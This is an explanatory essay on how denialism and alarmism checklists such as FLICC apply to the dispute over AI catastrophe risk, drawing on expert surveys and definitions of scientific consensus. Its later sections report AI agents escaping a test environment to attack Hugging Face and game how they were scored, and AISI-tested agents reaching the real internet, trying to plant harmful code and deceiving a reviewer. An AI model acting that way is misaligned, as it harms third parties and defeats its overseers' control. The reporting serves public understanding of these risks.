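# Checklists for denialism and alarmism in the dispute over AI risk

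## Checklists for spotting denial and alarmism

Denialism is the use of rhetorical tactics to make a settled question look open. Alarmism is raising more alarm than the evidence supports. In the disputes over tobacco and climate change, campaigners and scholars have accused one another of both for decades, and some of them drew up checklists to help outsiders recognise them. Each item on a checklist is a sign of denial or alarmism, such as quoting only the studies that suit the speaker. People now use the same checklists in the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some people who fear a catastrophe call their opponents denialists, and some of those opponents call them alarmists.

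A person with no technical training cannot tell whether engineers could keep control of a system cleverer than themselves, and specialists disagree about it. Such a person can still watch how people argue: whom they quote, how much proof they demand, and what they say about the other side's motives. Mark Hoofnagle, a physiologist who helped write the best-known checklist, was once in the same position with climate science. In blog posts from 2007, reprinted in Bear Market Economics' *The Problem of Science Denialists* (2012), he admitted that the subject was beyond him and that he did not understand its models, but he was confident that he could recognise people who kept asking for more evidence each time they got some.

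### From the tobacco industry to FLICC

The history behind the list begins in 1953, when American cigarette makers faced studies linking smoking to lung cancer. They hired Hill & Knowlton, then the most influential public relations firm in the United States. In *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, the historian Allan Brandt describes how its founder, John W. Hill, and his staff considered attacking researchers personally or assuring the public that cigarettes were safe. They dismissed both ideas as shortsighted and instead looked for scientists who already doubted the link, criticised statistical methods or had proposed another cause for cancer. In 1954 Hill and the heads of the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, and they paid for research to amplify those doubts, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

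Hill looked for scientists who had already voiced scepticism. This made the strategy effective but also hard to detect, since a newspaper reader in 1954 could not have told which doubts the industry was promoting. Internal documents later exposed the strategy. One from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson in 1969, described in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, contains the now-famous phrase "Doubt is our product".

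Mark Hoofnagle and his brother Chris, a lawyer, turned cases like this into a general list. In February 2007, Chris published an early version, the satirical *Denialists' Deck of Cards*, aimed at libertarian policy groups that opposed consumer protection. It named five tactics: conspiracy, selectivity, the fake expert, impossible expectations and metaphor. *What is Denialism?* (Hoofnagle and Hoofnagle, 2007) set out the full framework that April, with general fallacies of logic replacing metaphor. The brothers defined denialism as the "employment of rhetorical tactics to give the appearance of argument or legitimate debate" where there is none. They wrote that people use these tactics when they have few or no facts to set against a scientific consensus or overwhelming evidence.

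Two public health researchers, Diethelm and McKee (2009), brought the list into the academic literature in *Denialism*. They kept the five tactics as five "characteristic elements" and added examples, mostly from the tobacco industry. They also narrowed the Hoofnagles' definition, which had allowed for either a consensus or overwhelming evidence, to rejecting a proposition "on which a scientific consensus exists", a clause for which their footnote cites Wikipedia. Their advice was to stop debating the subject with denialists and to expose their tactics in public.

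A year later, the same two authors added a sixth item, the manufacture of doubt, in *How the growth of denialism undermines public health* (McKee and Diethelm, 2010), a feature in the medical journal *BMJ*. It means pointing to any scientific disagreement, real or imagined, as proof that the whole topic is contested and that action would be premature. This describes Hill's strategy well, but it is close to the definition of denialism itself, so it gives an outsider less to look for than the other five items do. McKee and Diethelm also offered a further test, that sceptics, unlike deniers, change their minds when new evidence arrives. They complained that people were already using the word too freely, citing the British government, which called critics of its economic policy "deficit deniers" although several Nobel laureates were among them.

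John Cook, who founded the climate website Skeptical Science, coined the acronym FLICC for the five tactics: fake experts, logical fallacies, impossible expectations, cherry-picking and conspiracy theories. In a 2020 post on the site, he recalls trying to make the tactics memorable while preparing a workshop for young climate activists in 2013. He dropped his first attempt, which began with fake experts, unrealistic expectations and cherry-picking, because the initials were starting to spell an obscenity. FLICC became the framework of a free online course in 2015.

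The five marks, with an example of each:

- Fake experts are people whom a campaign presents as authorities although they lack knowledge of the field or contradict what it has established. In the 1980s an executive at the cigarette maker Philip Morris drew up a plan to recruit scientists, known in the company as "Whitecoats", who would counter the evidence on second-hand smoke.
- Logical fallacies are arguments whose conclusion does not follow from their premises. One is the claim that the climate has changed naturally before, so the present change must be natural. Cook, in Skeptical Science's *The 5 characteristics of scientific denialism* (2010), compared this to arguing that arsonists never start bushfires because lightning has started some.
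- Impossible expectations are standards of proof that research cannot meet. In the early 1990s Philip Morris promoted guidelines under which an odds ratio of 2 or less (roughly, a disease no more than twice as common among exposed people) would not count as strong evidence of a cause. Studies of passive smoking typically find increases of 30 to 60%.
- Cherry-picking is citing the data or papers that support a position and ignoring the rest. A *BMJ* paper of 2003 found that exposure to other people's smoke did not raise the risk of lung cancer, and critics later showed that it had major flaws. Japan Tobacco International was still quoting it at the end of 2008.
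- Conspiracy theories explain agreement among experts by a secret plan. An internal Philip Morris report of 1983 described research on smoking as the work of an "anti-smoking industry", a cartel that set out to manufacture evidence.

Moving goalposts usually occurs with impossible expectations, though Hoofnagle treated them separately. People who move the goalposts get the evidence they asked for and then ask for more, while people with impossible expectations ask from the start for evidence that no one can provide.

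Later lists were longer. In *What Is Denialism?* (2024), Godulla and colleagues at Leipzig University reviewed 50 publications and collected eleven tactics, including questioning scientists' personal motives and presenting an issue as a threat to individual freedom. They also found that scholars still did not agree on a definition of denialism. Cook's 2020 table has 31 entries, including oversimplification, slippery slopes and attacks on the person. Almost any long argument about a contested subject will match at least one entry in a list of that size, and Cook had warned in 2010 that not every argument from a climate sceptic uses the tactics of denial.

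### What an outsider can see

The fake expert is among the hardest marks to spot. Cook's table defines the term as an unqualified person or institution, which an outsider can check by looking up a degree and a publication record. Diethelm and McKee used it for people who purport to be experts but whose views are "entirely inconsistent with established knowledge". To apply that definition, the outsider has to know what the established knowledge is. Hoofnagle combined the two criteria and named people as examples, including Patrick Michaels and Richard Lindzen. Both were trained scientists who had worked on the atmosphere and climate, so they must be on the list because of their views, but an outsider turns to a checklist because he cannot judge those views himself.

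The conspiracy mark has a different weakness, which Diethelm and McKee acknowledged. Some conspiracies are real, and the tobacco companies took part in one. A US judge found in 2006, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, that over more than 50 years they had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public". Someone who said so in 1960, without the documents, would have shown a mark of denialism and been right. Hoofnagle's version is more careful because he objected only to people who assert a conspiracy without evidence, but an outsider who uses it has to weigh the evidence for the conspiracy.

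The whole list is hard to apply because denialism is defined partly by motive. Godulla and colleagues define it as a "motivated, systematic use of rhetorical tactics", which excludes people who are merely mistaken. De Camargo (2026), in *Social Studies of Science and denialism*, calls this feature central and potentially problematic, because intentions are hard to establish. In the tobacco case, previously undisclosed internal documents removed the difficulty. He adds that a conflict of interest does not automatically disqualify research. Outsiders to a live dispute seldom have internal documents and see only the arguments, which an honest dissenter and a hired one may word the same way.

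West (2016), writing on a blog run by the climatologist Judith Curry, called the framework "inadequately testable". That criticism is fair for the items that depend on motive or established knowledge, but less so for cherry-picking, which a reader can test by looking up the papers a speaker left out. Eurozine's *unreasonable doubt* warns against stretching the term "denialism" until it reduces the room for debate. Its example is a book by the journalist Michael Specter that applies the term to campaigns against vaccination and genetically modified food, as well as to activism for alternative medicine.

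### Alarmism has no standard list

Nobody has produced an equivalent of FLICC for alarmism. The nearest thing is probably the framework of Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, for recognising panics over new technology. Critics of alarmism do, however, return to the same few marks:

- A fear appeal tries to persuade by frightening people, with little said about how likely the danger is.
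- Threat inflation presents a danger as larger or more urgent than a disinterested reading of the evidence would support.
- Certainty of doom treats a possible catastrophe as sure to happen, or as beyond dispute.
- Failed dates are forecasts of disaster by a certain year, when the year has passed and the disaster has not come.

Nerlich (2013), in *Moderation impossible?*, traced the word "alarmist" through major newspapers and found it applied to climate change as early as 1980. In January 1989 Michaels, the climatologist whom Hoofnagle later listed as a fake expert, published an article in the *Washington Post* called "The Greenhouse climate of fear". He quoted Al Gore, then a senator, as saying that the existence of an unprecedented ecological crisis was no longer open to any serious dispute, and he warned that policies based on a "politics of fear" might do more harm than good. He was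 accusing the other side of two marks of alarmism, appeals to fear and certainty. James Hansen, a physicist and by then the most prominent scientist warning of global warming, replied a month later under a headline in which he denied being an alarmist. Nerlich found that the two men were still making much the same arguments in 2013.

Michaels accepted that the greenhouse effect was real but thought it benefited life on earth, while Hansen thought it had begun to make extreme weather more frequent. Readers therefore could not tell whether Hansen was an alarmist without judging which of them was right about the effects of warming.

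The climate scientist James Risbey examined the difference between "alarming" and "alarmist" in a 2008 study. A claim is alarming if it would be frightening to learn that it was true, and alarmist if it goes beyond the evidence. A doctor who tells a patient that a tumour is malignant says something alarming, but she is not being alarmist if the biopsy supports it. Of the four marks, threat inflation is the least useful to an outsider, since recognising it requires knowing how large the threat is. An outsider can see fear appeals, certainty and failed dates in the text itself. However, a true warning can also contain fear appeals and certainty, and a forecaster who gets the year wrong may still be right about the danger.

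### Who disagrees about AI

The checklists come from disputes that had, or seemed to have, two sides, whereas the dispute over AI involves at least four groups.

Risk proponents hold that advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The most eminent are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made current AI systems possible. Proponents disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about it since the 2000s, thinks it is nearly certain if anyone builds a system much more intelligent than people. Others put the chance at a few per cent and still consider that intolerable.

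Capability sceptics doubt that AI systems can do, or soon will do, what others claim for them. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio. He expects that language models (systems trained to predict text) will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he dismisses fears of extinction. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares much of LeCun's doubt about language models, but in 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he asked the US Senate for regulation.

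Other critics, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, put present harms first. They have written about biased systems, exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies, and they regard talk of a future catastrophe as a distraction from these harms. That makes them risk sceptics, people who think the risk of catastrophe is small, unproven or a distraction. They also want much stricter rules for the industry.

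Some industry figures oppose restraint. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expects AI to become enormously capable and do enormous good, and he thinks regulation would get in the way. He is a risk sceptic like Bender, but they disagree almost completely about AI's capability. Others in the industry do not share his position. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who run leading AI companies, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

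People's views on what AI will be able to do, whether it could cause a catastrophe and whether governments should restrain it can vary almost independently, so these positions do not divide into believers and deniers. They do not divide by credentials either, since the three winners of one prize split two to one.

A reader who applies a checklist to a whole side can mistake disagreement within that side for self-contradiction. Cook's table of the marks of denial includes believing contradictory things at once, such as that scientists fabricated the temperature record and that the record shows cooling. Risk sceptics as a group say both that AI is too weak to be dangerous and that it is powerful enough to transform the economy, but Bender makes the first claim and Andreessen the second, so neither is being inconsistent. A reader could make the same mistake about risk proponents, some of whom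 say that doom is certain and others that it is unlikely but worth insuring against.

The speaker, then, is the right unit to examine, but even there a mark helps only if it occurs more often with unsound claims than with sound ones. (Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, and a ratio of 1 means the mark is no evidence either way.) The published lists were not compiled in a way that establishes this. Diethelm and McKee illustrated their five characteristics with people they already held to be wrong about smoking, vaccines, HIV or the climate, and did not count how often people who turned out to be right had argued the same way. Hoofnagle wrote that a denialist's first reaction to the label is to throw it back at the accuser. An honest sceptic would very likely do that too, in which case the reaction is not evidence of denialism. Cherry-picking, demands for impossible proof, accusations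 of hidden interests and certainty of doom may likewise be no more common among people who are wrong than among people who are right.

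## Whether AI risk has a consensus that can be denied

People who call risk sceptics denialists rely on two premises. The first is that denial means using rhetoric to reject something on which scientists agree, and the second is that scientists agree that advanced AI is a serious risk. They conclude that people who use rhetoric to reject that risk are in denial. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether the definition of denial is right and whether scientists do agree.

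### Why the definition asks for a consensus

Diethelm and McKee's consensus condition, which requires that experts agree, gives outsiders something they can check. Someone who cannot work out whether carbon dioxide is warming the planet can still find out that nearly all climate scientists think it is. The condition also protects people who argue about questions that really are open. Without it, anyone who argued badly for any view could count as a denialist.

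If denial means rejecting a consensus, the tobacco industry's campaign was not denial in its early years, although its tactics hardly changed afterwards. When John Hill and the cigarette makers founded their research committee in 1954, doctors were still arguing about whether smoking caused lung cancer, and the US Surgeon General did not formally conclude that it did until 1964. The Hoofnagles' definition fits the case better because it also covered the denial of overwhelming evidence. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, uses the term "politicized scepticism" for public doubt that serves some purpose other than better understanding, whether or not there is a consensus. A risk sceptic could therefore mislead the public without being in denial.

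A consensus also requires experts to agree on a definite claim. In climate science the claim is that human activity has caused most of the recent warming, and studies of climate scientists and their papers usually put agreement above 90%. "AI risk" is much vaguer, because people use the term for both biased hiring software and human extinction.

### Yampolskiy's consensus

The fullest attempt to apply the idea of denialism to AI is *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety. The paper adapts Wikipedia's account of climate change denial to define AI risk denial as "denial, dismissal, or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk".

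This definition is wider than the standard one because it does not mention rhetorical tactics. A researcher who read all the literature, argued fairly and reached the wrong conclusion would have "unwarranted doubt" and so would be in denial. Yampolskiy also kept the idea of implicit denial, in which people accept the science but fail to act on it. That would arguably include the heads of AI companies who signed the 2023 statement on extinction and went on building more powerful systems.

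The definition still requires a consensus, and Yampolskiy claims that a broad one exists "in the AI Safety community, and beyond it". He cites open letters with thousands of signatures and the coalitions that companies have formed. But the consensus he describes is that it is important to spend resources on making AI safe and beneficial. A researcher can agree with that and still think human extinction from AI is a fantasy. Open letters are also poor evidence of how many experts hold a view, because nobody counts the people who decided not to sign.

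Surveys from the period support the modest claim about resources fairly well. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 2016. The question described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Researchers were much more sceptical of the "intelligence explosion" argument that many risk proponents relied on, which held that AI systems would soon improve themselves so quickly that they far surpassed human abilities. In the 2016 survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% thought this argument was probably right and 50% probably wrong.

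Yampolskiy quotes a 2009 panel of the main professional society for AI, which was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of AI on a large scale. He also writes in his conclusion that AI safety grew up outside the universities because most mainstream AI researchers were sceptics. Yet earlier in the same paper he lists "Majority of AI Researchers is not Worried" among the objections that come from bias, and says that it misrepresents what researchers think.

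His main answer is that the majority does not matter. If every mathematician believed that 2 + 2 = 5, he writes, it would still be false, and he points out that most scientists were wrong about continental drift shortly before they changed their minds. He is right about continental drift, which Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 and most geologists did not accept until the 1960s. But if majority opinion is no evidence of the truth, a consensus cannot show that risk sceptics are wrong either, and his definition of denial has no basis.

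Critics often fault deniers for appeals like the one to Wegener. Creationists and people who reject climate science have compared themselves with Galileo so often that their critics call it the "Galileo gambit". The usual reply is that most lone dissenters were mistaken and that people remember the few who were not. The appeal does not make Yampolskiy a denier, but an outsider who treated the gambit as a mark of denial would have to count it against him, even though he was trying to identify the deniers.

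In the paper's most careful passage, Yampolskiy separates present AI systems from future ones. He calls it "pure denialism" to deny that existing systems pose risks. For doubts about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he thinks "skepticism" is the reasonable word, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that does not exist. He therefore drops the charge of denial for the risk that people argue about most. But he does not keep to this concession, and later writes that a sharp mind could hardly study the best literature on AI risk and remain unconvinced, that developers carry the burden of proof, and that education is the only way to make "AI risk denialism" less common.

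### What AI researchers think now

Opinion has shifted since 2021. The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed researchers about the future of AI since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round. The researchers answered in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026.

According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a report on a Hungarian financial news site, the project emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. In the most quoted question, respondents estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This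 wording comes from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), whose organisers adapted the question from the 2023 round. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very large numbers.

A median does not measure agreement, and the researchers' answers were far apart. Richard Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1% or less and a quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that none exists on this subject.

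Hanania is right about the size of the risk, but the answers do show that some statements are false. Three-quarters of the respondents put the chance at 1% or more, so a commentator who tells the public that no serious researcher believes in such a catastrophe is wrong about the researchers, whatever the truth about AI. Whether a 1% chance of extinction is "serious" depends on how much people would give up to avoid it, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

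Some researchers distrust the survey altogether. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the professional society whose panel Yampolskiy quoted, declined to take part in the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective and that some required respondents to assume machines would outperform people at every task. If others refused for the same reason, the respondents would be more worried than researchers in general. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace blames the survey's weaker reputation on misunderstandings of its method.

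The question's wording made some difference in the 2023 survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on that survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In the 2024 survey, the mean hardly changed when the project pooled three versions of the question. The views of the 90% who did not reply are unknown.

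The sample may also miss worried people. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues the project drew its names from. The answers also date from well before the incidents of summer 2026.

Survey results also depend on the question. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% raised existential risk when they could name any concern. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%) as more common answers, though more than 3% worried about controlling future AI. These results are compatible with the AI Impacts figures, since a person may give extinction a 10% chance and still think first of deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said AI spreading false information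 warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals.

The respondents also split almost evenly on policy: 34% said a faster pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% said a slower one and 29% said the present one. But 72% wanted more research on AI safety. This support is close to the consensus Yampolskiy described in 2021, which has held up well. Very few risk sceptics deny that consensus, however, and their critics accuse them of denying something else.

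### International reports and forecasters

Reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change grade how confident scientists are in each finding, and governments approve the summaries line by line. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Its disclaimer describes it as a synthesis of research that does not necessarily represent the views of its chair, its individual contributors or the governments that supported it. An earlier edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states that its contributors "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. A risk proponent can cite these reports for particular findings, but not as proof that scientists agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

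The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a standing panel of experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public for specific predictions, and later scores them. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the panel's median expert expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040, but expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. Bloomberg's journalists, whose article appears in Greek in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, called the institute's polling the best attempt they knew of. They wrote that nobody knows whether AI will kill everyone, and that it probably will not, though the odds that it will are disturbingly high.

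The same institute had already tried to find out why informed people disagree so much. In 2024 it published the results of an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would settle their dispute. Of the 22 participants, those concerned about AI were all specialists in the field, while the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The institute asked both groups for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, then had them look for the questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do most to change their minds.

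The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The answer to one of the best questions they found could be expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The two groups were much closer when the institute asked about severe harm to humanity from AI in the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

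The study has too few participants to show how common each view is, but it counts against the idea that education would cure risk scepticism. These sceptics had heard the arguments at length from people who believed them, and they still put the risk more than a hundred times lower than those people did. The lasting disagreement doesn't necessarily show that either group was stubborn. McKee and Diethelm's test for a genuine sceptic is whether he changes his mind when new evidence arrives, and these participants mostly received arguments.

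### Four claims under one name

Much of the confusion goes away when one asks separately about what AI systems can do now, how they have misbehaved, whether people could lose control of them, and whether they could cause human extinction.

Researchers can check what a system did on a given task and seldom disagree about that for long, but they do disagree about what the results mean. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers about artificial general intelligence, which it defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% thought it existed already, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The poll is too small to give reliable percentages, but it shows that published researchers can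 look at the same systems and disagree about whether artificial general intelligence has already been achieved.

The evidence that AI systems misbehave is firmer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack although the news was bad for its reputation, and invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test scored them and to get around it. No survey of experts is needed to establish that the attack happened, because the evidence is overwhelming, which is the Hoofnagles' alternative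 condition. Someone who insisted that AI agents never break out of their tests could therefore fairly be called a denialist.

The attack's implications for the future are a separate question. It showed that the developers did not have their agents under control, but cheating on a test does not show that the agents want power. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Tom Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) that the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and called them sci-fi. The 25 leading researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI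 R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were also divided, but over whether AI systems will start improving themselves at an ever faster rate.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he described this as his personal view and said that the risk from today's models is low. The two statements are consistent because the first is about future systems and the second is about present ones. An opponent who quoted only one of them would misrepresent his view.

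The word "catastrophe" causes similar trouble. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. If business continues as usual, they gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single bad hurricane can cost that much. The result is therefore almost no evidence about extinction, though it sounds far more alarming than the AI Impacts results.

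| Claim | What experts report | Level of agreement | Could rejecting it be denial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capabilities: AI systems perform many demanding tasks | Results on particular tasks are open to checking; researchers in the poll that Playtech reports differ on whether general intelligence already exists | High on particular results, low on what they amount to | Yes for documented results, no for their interpretation |
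| Observed misbehaviour: AI agents have acted against their developers' wishes | OpenAI and outside investigators documented the attack on Hugging Face | High on the events, lower on what they imply | Yes, because the evidence is overwhelming |
| Loss of control: people could permanently lose control of advanced AI | 46% of AI Impacts' respondents were substantially or extremely concerned about powerful AI with badly set goals; interviewed researchers were divided on self-improving AI | Moderate that it deserves study, low on how likely it is | No |
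| Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | AI Impacts found a median of 10%, with a quarter of answers at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more | Low on the probability; most reject a figure of zero | No, though it is false that no serious researcher believes in the risk |

The argument for calling risk sceptics denialists therefore holds for the first two claims, which few of the better-known sceptics dispute, but fails for the last two. A risk proponent might reply that the evidence for the last two is strong even though experts disagree. That may be true, but the proponent then has to present that evidence, and calling sceptics denialists does not strengthen it.

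### Who counts as an expert

All these results depend on who is asked. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a version of the AI Impacts question, and the mean answer was 50.5%. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania reports that one of them, Geoffrey Irving, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

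Each side can therefore accuse the other of relying on fake experts, the first mark in FLICC. Yampolskiy would discount the opinions of two groups. "Non-experts" are people without training in AI safety, such as web developers, psychologists and "professional atheists". He points out that nobody asks business executives or lawyers how to treat cancer. "Wrong experts" are AI researchers who have not specialised in safety. He compares them to an expert on cement, who does not necessarily know where to put the emergency exits.

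The comparison with cement is fair, because a person can spend a career teaching computers to recognise images without considering how a capable system might escape its operators. But counting only safety researchers would almost guarantee agreement, because many of them chose the field out of concern about the risk.

The same objection could be made to oncologists, who also choose their field because they think cancer matters, but nobody holds it against them. Oncologists, however, see whether their patients recover. Safety researchers get comparable feedback about how existing models misbehave, so outsiders have good reason to give their opinion extra weight on that subject. Neither they nor the people who build AI systems get such feedback about extinction, and forecasters have earned their records mostly on questions settled within a few years.

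Yampolskiy does not apply his own "wrong experts" rule evenly. He lists citing Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and Bill Gates as a good practice for explaining AI risk to the public. Russell is a leading AI researcher, but Hawking was a physicist and Gates is best known as a business executive. When critics complain that many safety researchers do not write code, he answers that nobody has to write code to understand the danger. Anyone who applied the rule strictly would have to discount Hinton and Bengio as well as LeCun.

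In his conclusion he suggests that scientists from outside the field should serve as juries to judge the evidence, because safety researchers and sceptics both have biases. The idea is sensible, but the jurors would all belong to the group he earlier called non-experts.

An outsider can still use the fake-experts item on the checklist to spot a campaign that presents someone with no relevant knowledge as an authority, but not to choose between AI developers, AI risk researchers and professional forecasters.

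### Denying the risk and denying the technology

Some writers use "AI denialism" differently, to mean the belief that AI does not work as well as people claim. The political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, applies it to press coverage and begins with articles that portray chatbots as incompetent. Louis Rosenberg, who runs Unanimous AI, made the accusation in "The rise of AI denialism", a Big Think essay that a forum user, C C (2025), reproduced in part in *The rise of AI denialism*. Rosenberg asks why the public believes that AI is stalling, that its output is "slop" and that the boom is a bubble. He answers that society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because people may soon lose their intellectual supremacy to machines.

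He does care about risk. In a passage that Emily Bender (2026) quotes in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, he predicts that AI agents will soon be part of everyday life and will influence the people who deal with them, and he warns that denial makes it harder to prepare. But he is criticizing people who doubt the technology, and the danger he describes there is manipulation, not extinction.

The three beliefs Rosenberg attacks need different answers. The belief that AI is stalling looks wrong, because in September 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that AI systems were answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades. Whether the boom is a bubble is a question about prices, and a technology can work well and still ruin its investors, as the railways did in the nineteenth century. Rosenberg cites the "staggering" level of investment as a sign of what is coming, which will not persuade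 anyone who thinks the investors are mistaken. His talk of grief is also premature, because a psychological explanation of an error is useful only after someone has shown that it is an error.

Bender, who puts present harms first, replied in January 2026. She complained that Rosenberg argued with unnamed "pundits" and "influencers", so readers could not check what his opponents had said. Her main objection was that the word "denialism" makes critics look frightened or badly informed, when they understand the technology and are fighting how companies build and use it. She wants rules on data and labour that would restrain those companies, and she rejects a framing she thinks enthusiasts and doomers share.

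A second reply, Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (2026), describes the label as a way of declaring victory without dealing with the other person's views. The complaint is reasonable, but it does not settle whether AI is stalling, and someone called a denialist can use it to avoid that question too.

Whether Bender counts as a denialist depends on what she is supposed to be denying. By Rosenberg's usage she is one, because she doubts the promise of AI. Yampolskiy reserves his harshest label for people who reject every concern about AI, including concerns about systems already in use, so it does not fit Bender, who has spent years documenting the harm such systems do. Under his careful passage, she would be a sceptic about superintelligence.

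Her reply does not defend everything she says, though. Refusing to accept a technology is a political choice, which no test result can refute. But she also rejects the premise that AI has "promise", which is partly a claim about what the systems can do, and she could be wrong about that even if she calls her position resistance.

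## Cherry-picking by both sides

Of the five FLICC marks, cherry-picking looks the easiest for an outsider to check, because the missing evidence is often public. A speaker cherry-picks when he chooses evidence because it supports his conclusion and leaves out evidence that he knows, or should know, points the other way. Nobody can cite everything, so an omission is a fault only if the missing evidence would have changed the overall impression and the speaker had good reason to know about it. A speaker who quotes a press release without reading the study behind it should have known what the study found, but nobody can be expected to know about contrary evidence that opponents kept secret.

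Using an example to show that something can happen is not cherry-picking. One good case is enough to show that AI agents can deceive strangers without being told to, but anyone who claims that agents tend to do this needs to know how often it happens. Reporting a worst case is also fair if the speaker identifies it as one. Engineers plan for worst cases too when they design bridges for the heaviest load they expect.

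Honest disagreement over which evidence is relevant is hard to tell apart from cherry-picking. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that AI capability has no proper unit. Unlike a degree Celsius, a point on an AI test doesn't represent a fixed amount, so scores alone cannot settle whether progress is exponential or has stalled. Two people can rely on different tests, for reasons they would defend in public, and reach opposite conclusions without hiding anything. A cherry-picker would switch tests if the results stopped supporting their side, but a reader can seldom detect that from a single article.

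### One test, 122 runs

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. Some of the agents went onto the real internet and acted against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person reviewing it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the institute ran the test 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs.

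Risk proponents and sceptics can both mislead people with correct figures. A proponent who wants to alarm people can report "19 unsanctioned actions", while a sceptic who wants to reassure them can report that 112 of 122 runs (92%) had none.

The first figure sounds like 19 occasions on which an AI went out of control. AISI says that the 19 were not separate incidents and that most belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. If an agent takes six steps towards one goal, a count of actions records six. The second figure is misleading because it pools models that behaved very differently:

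| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
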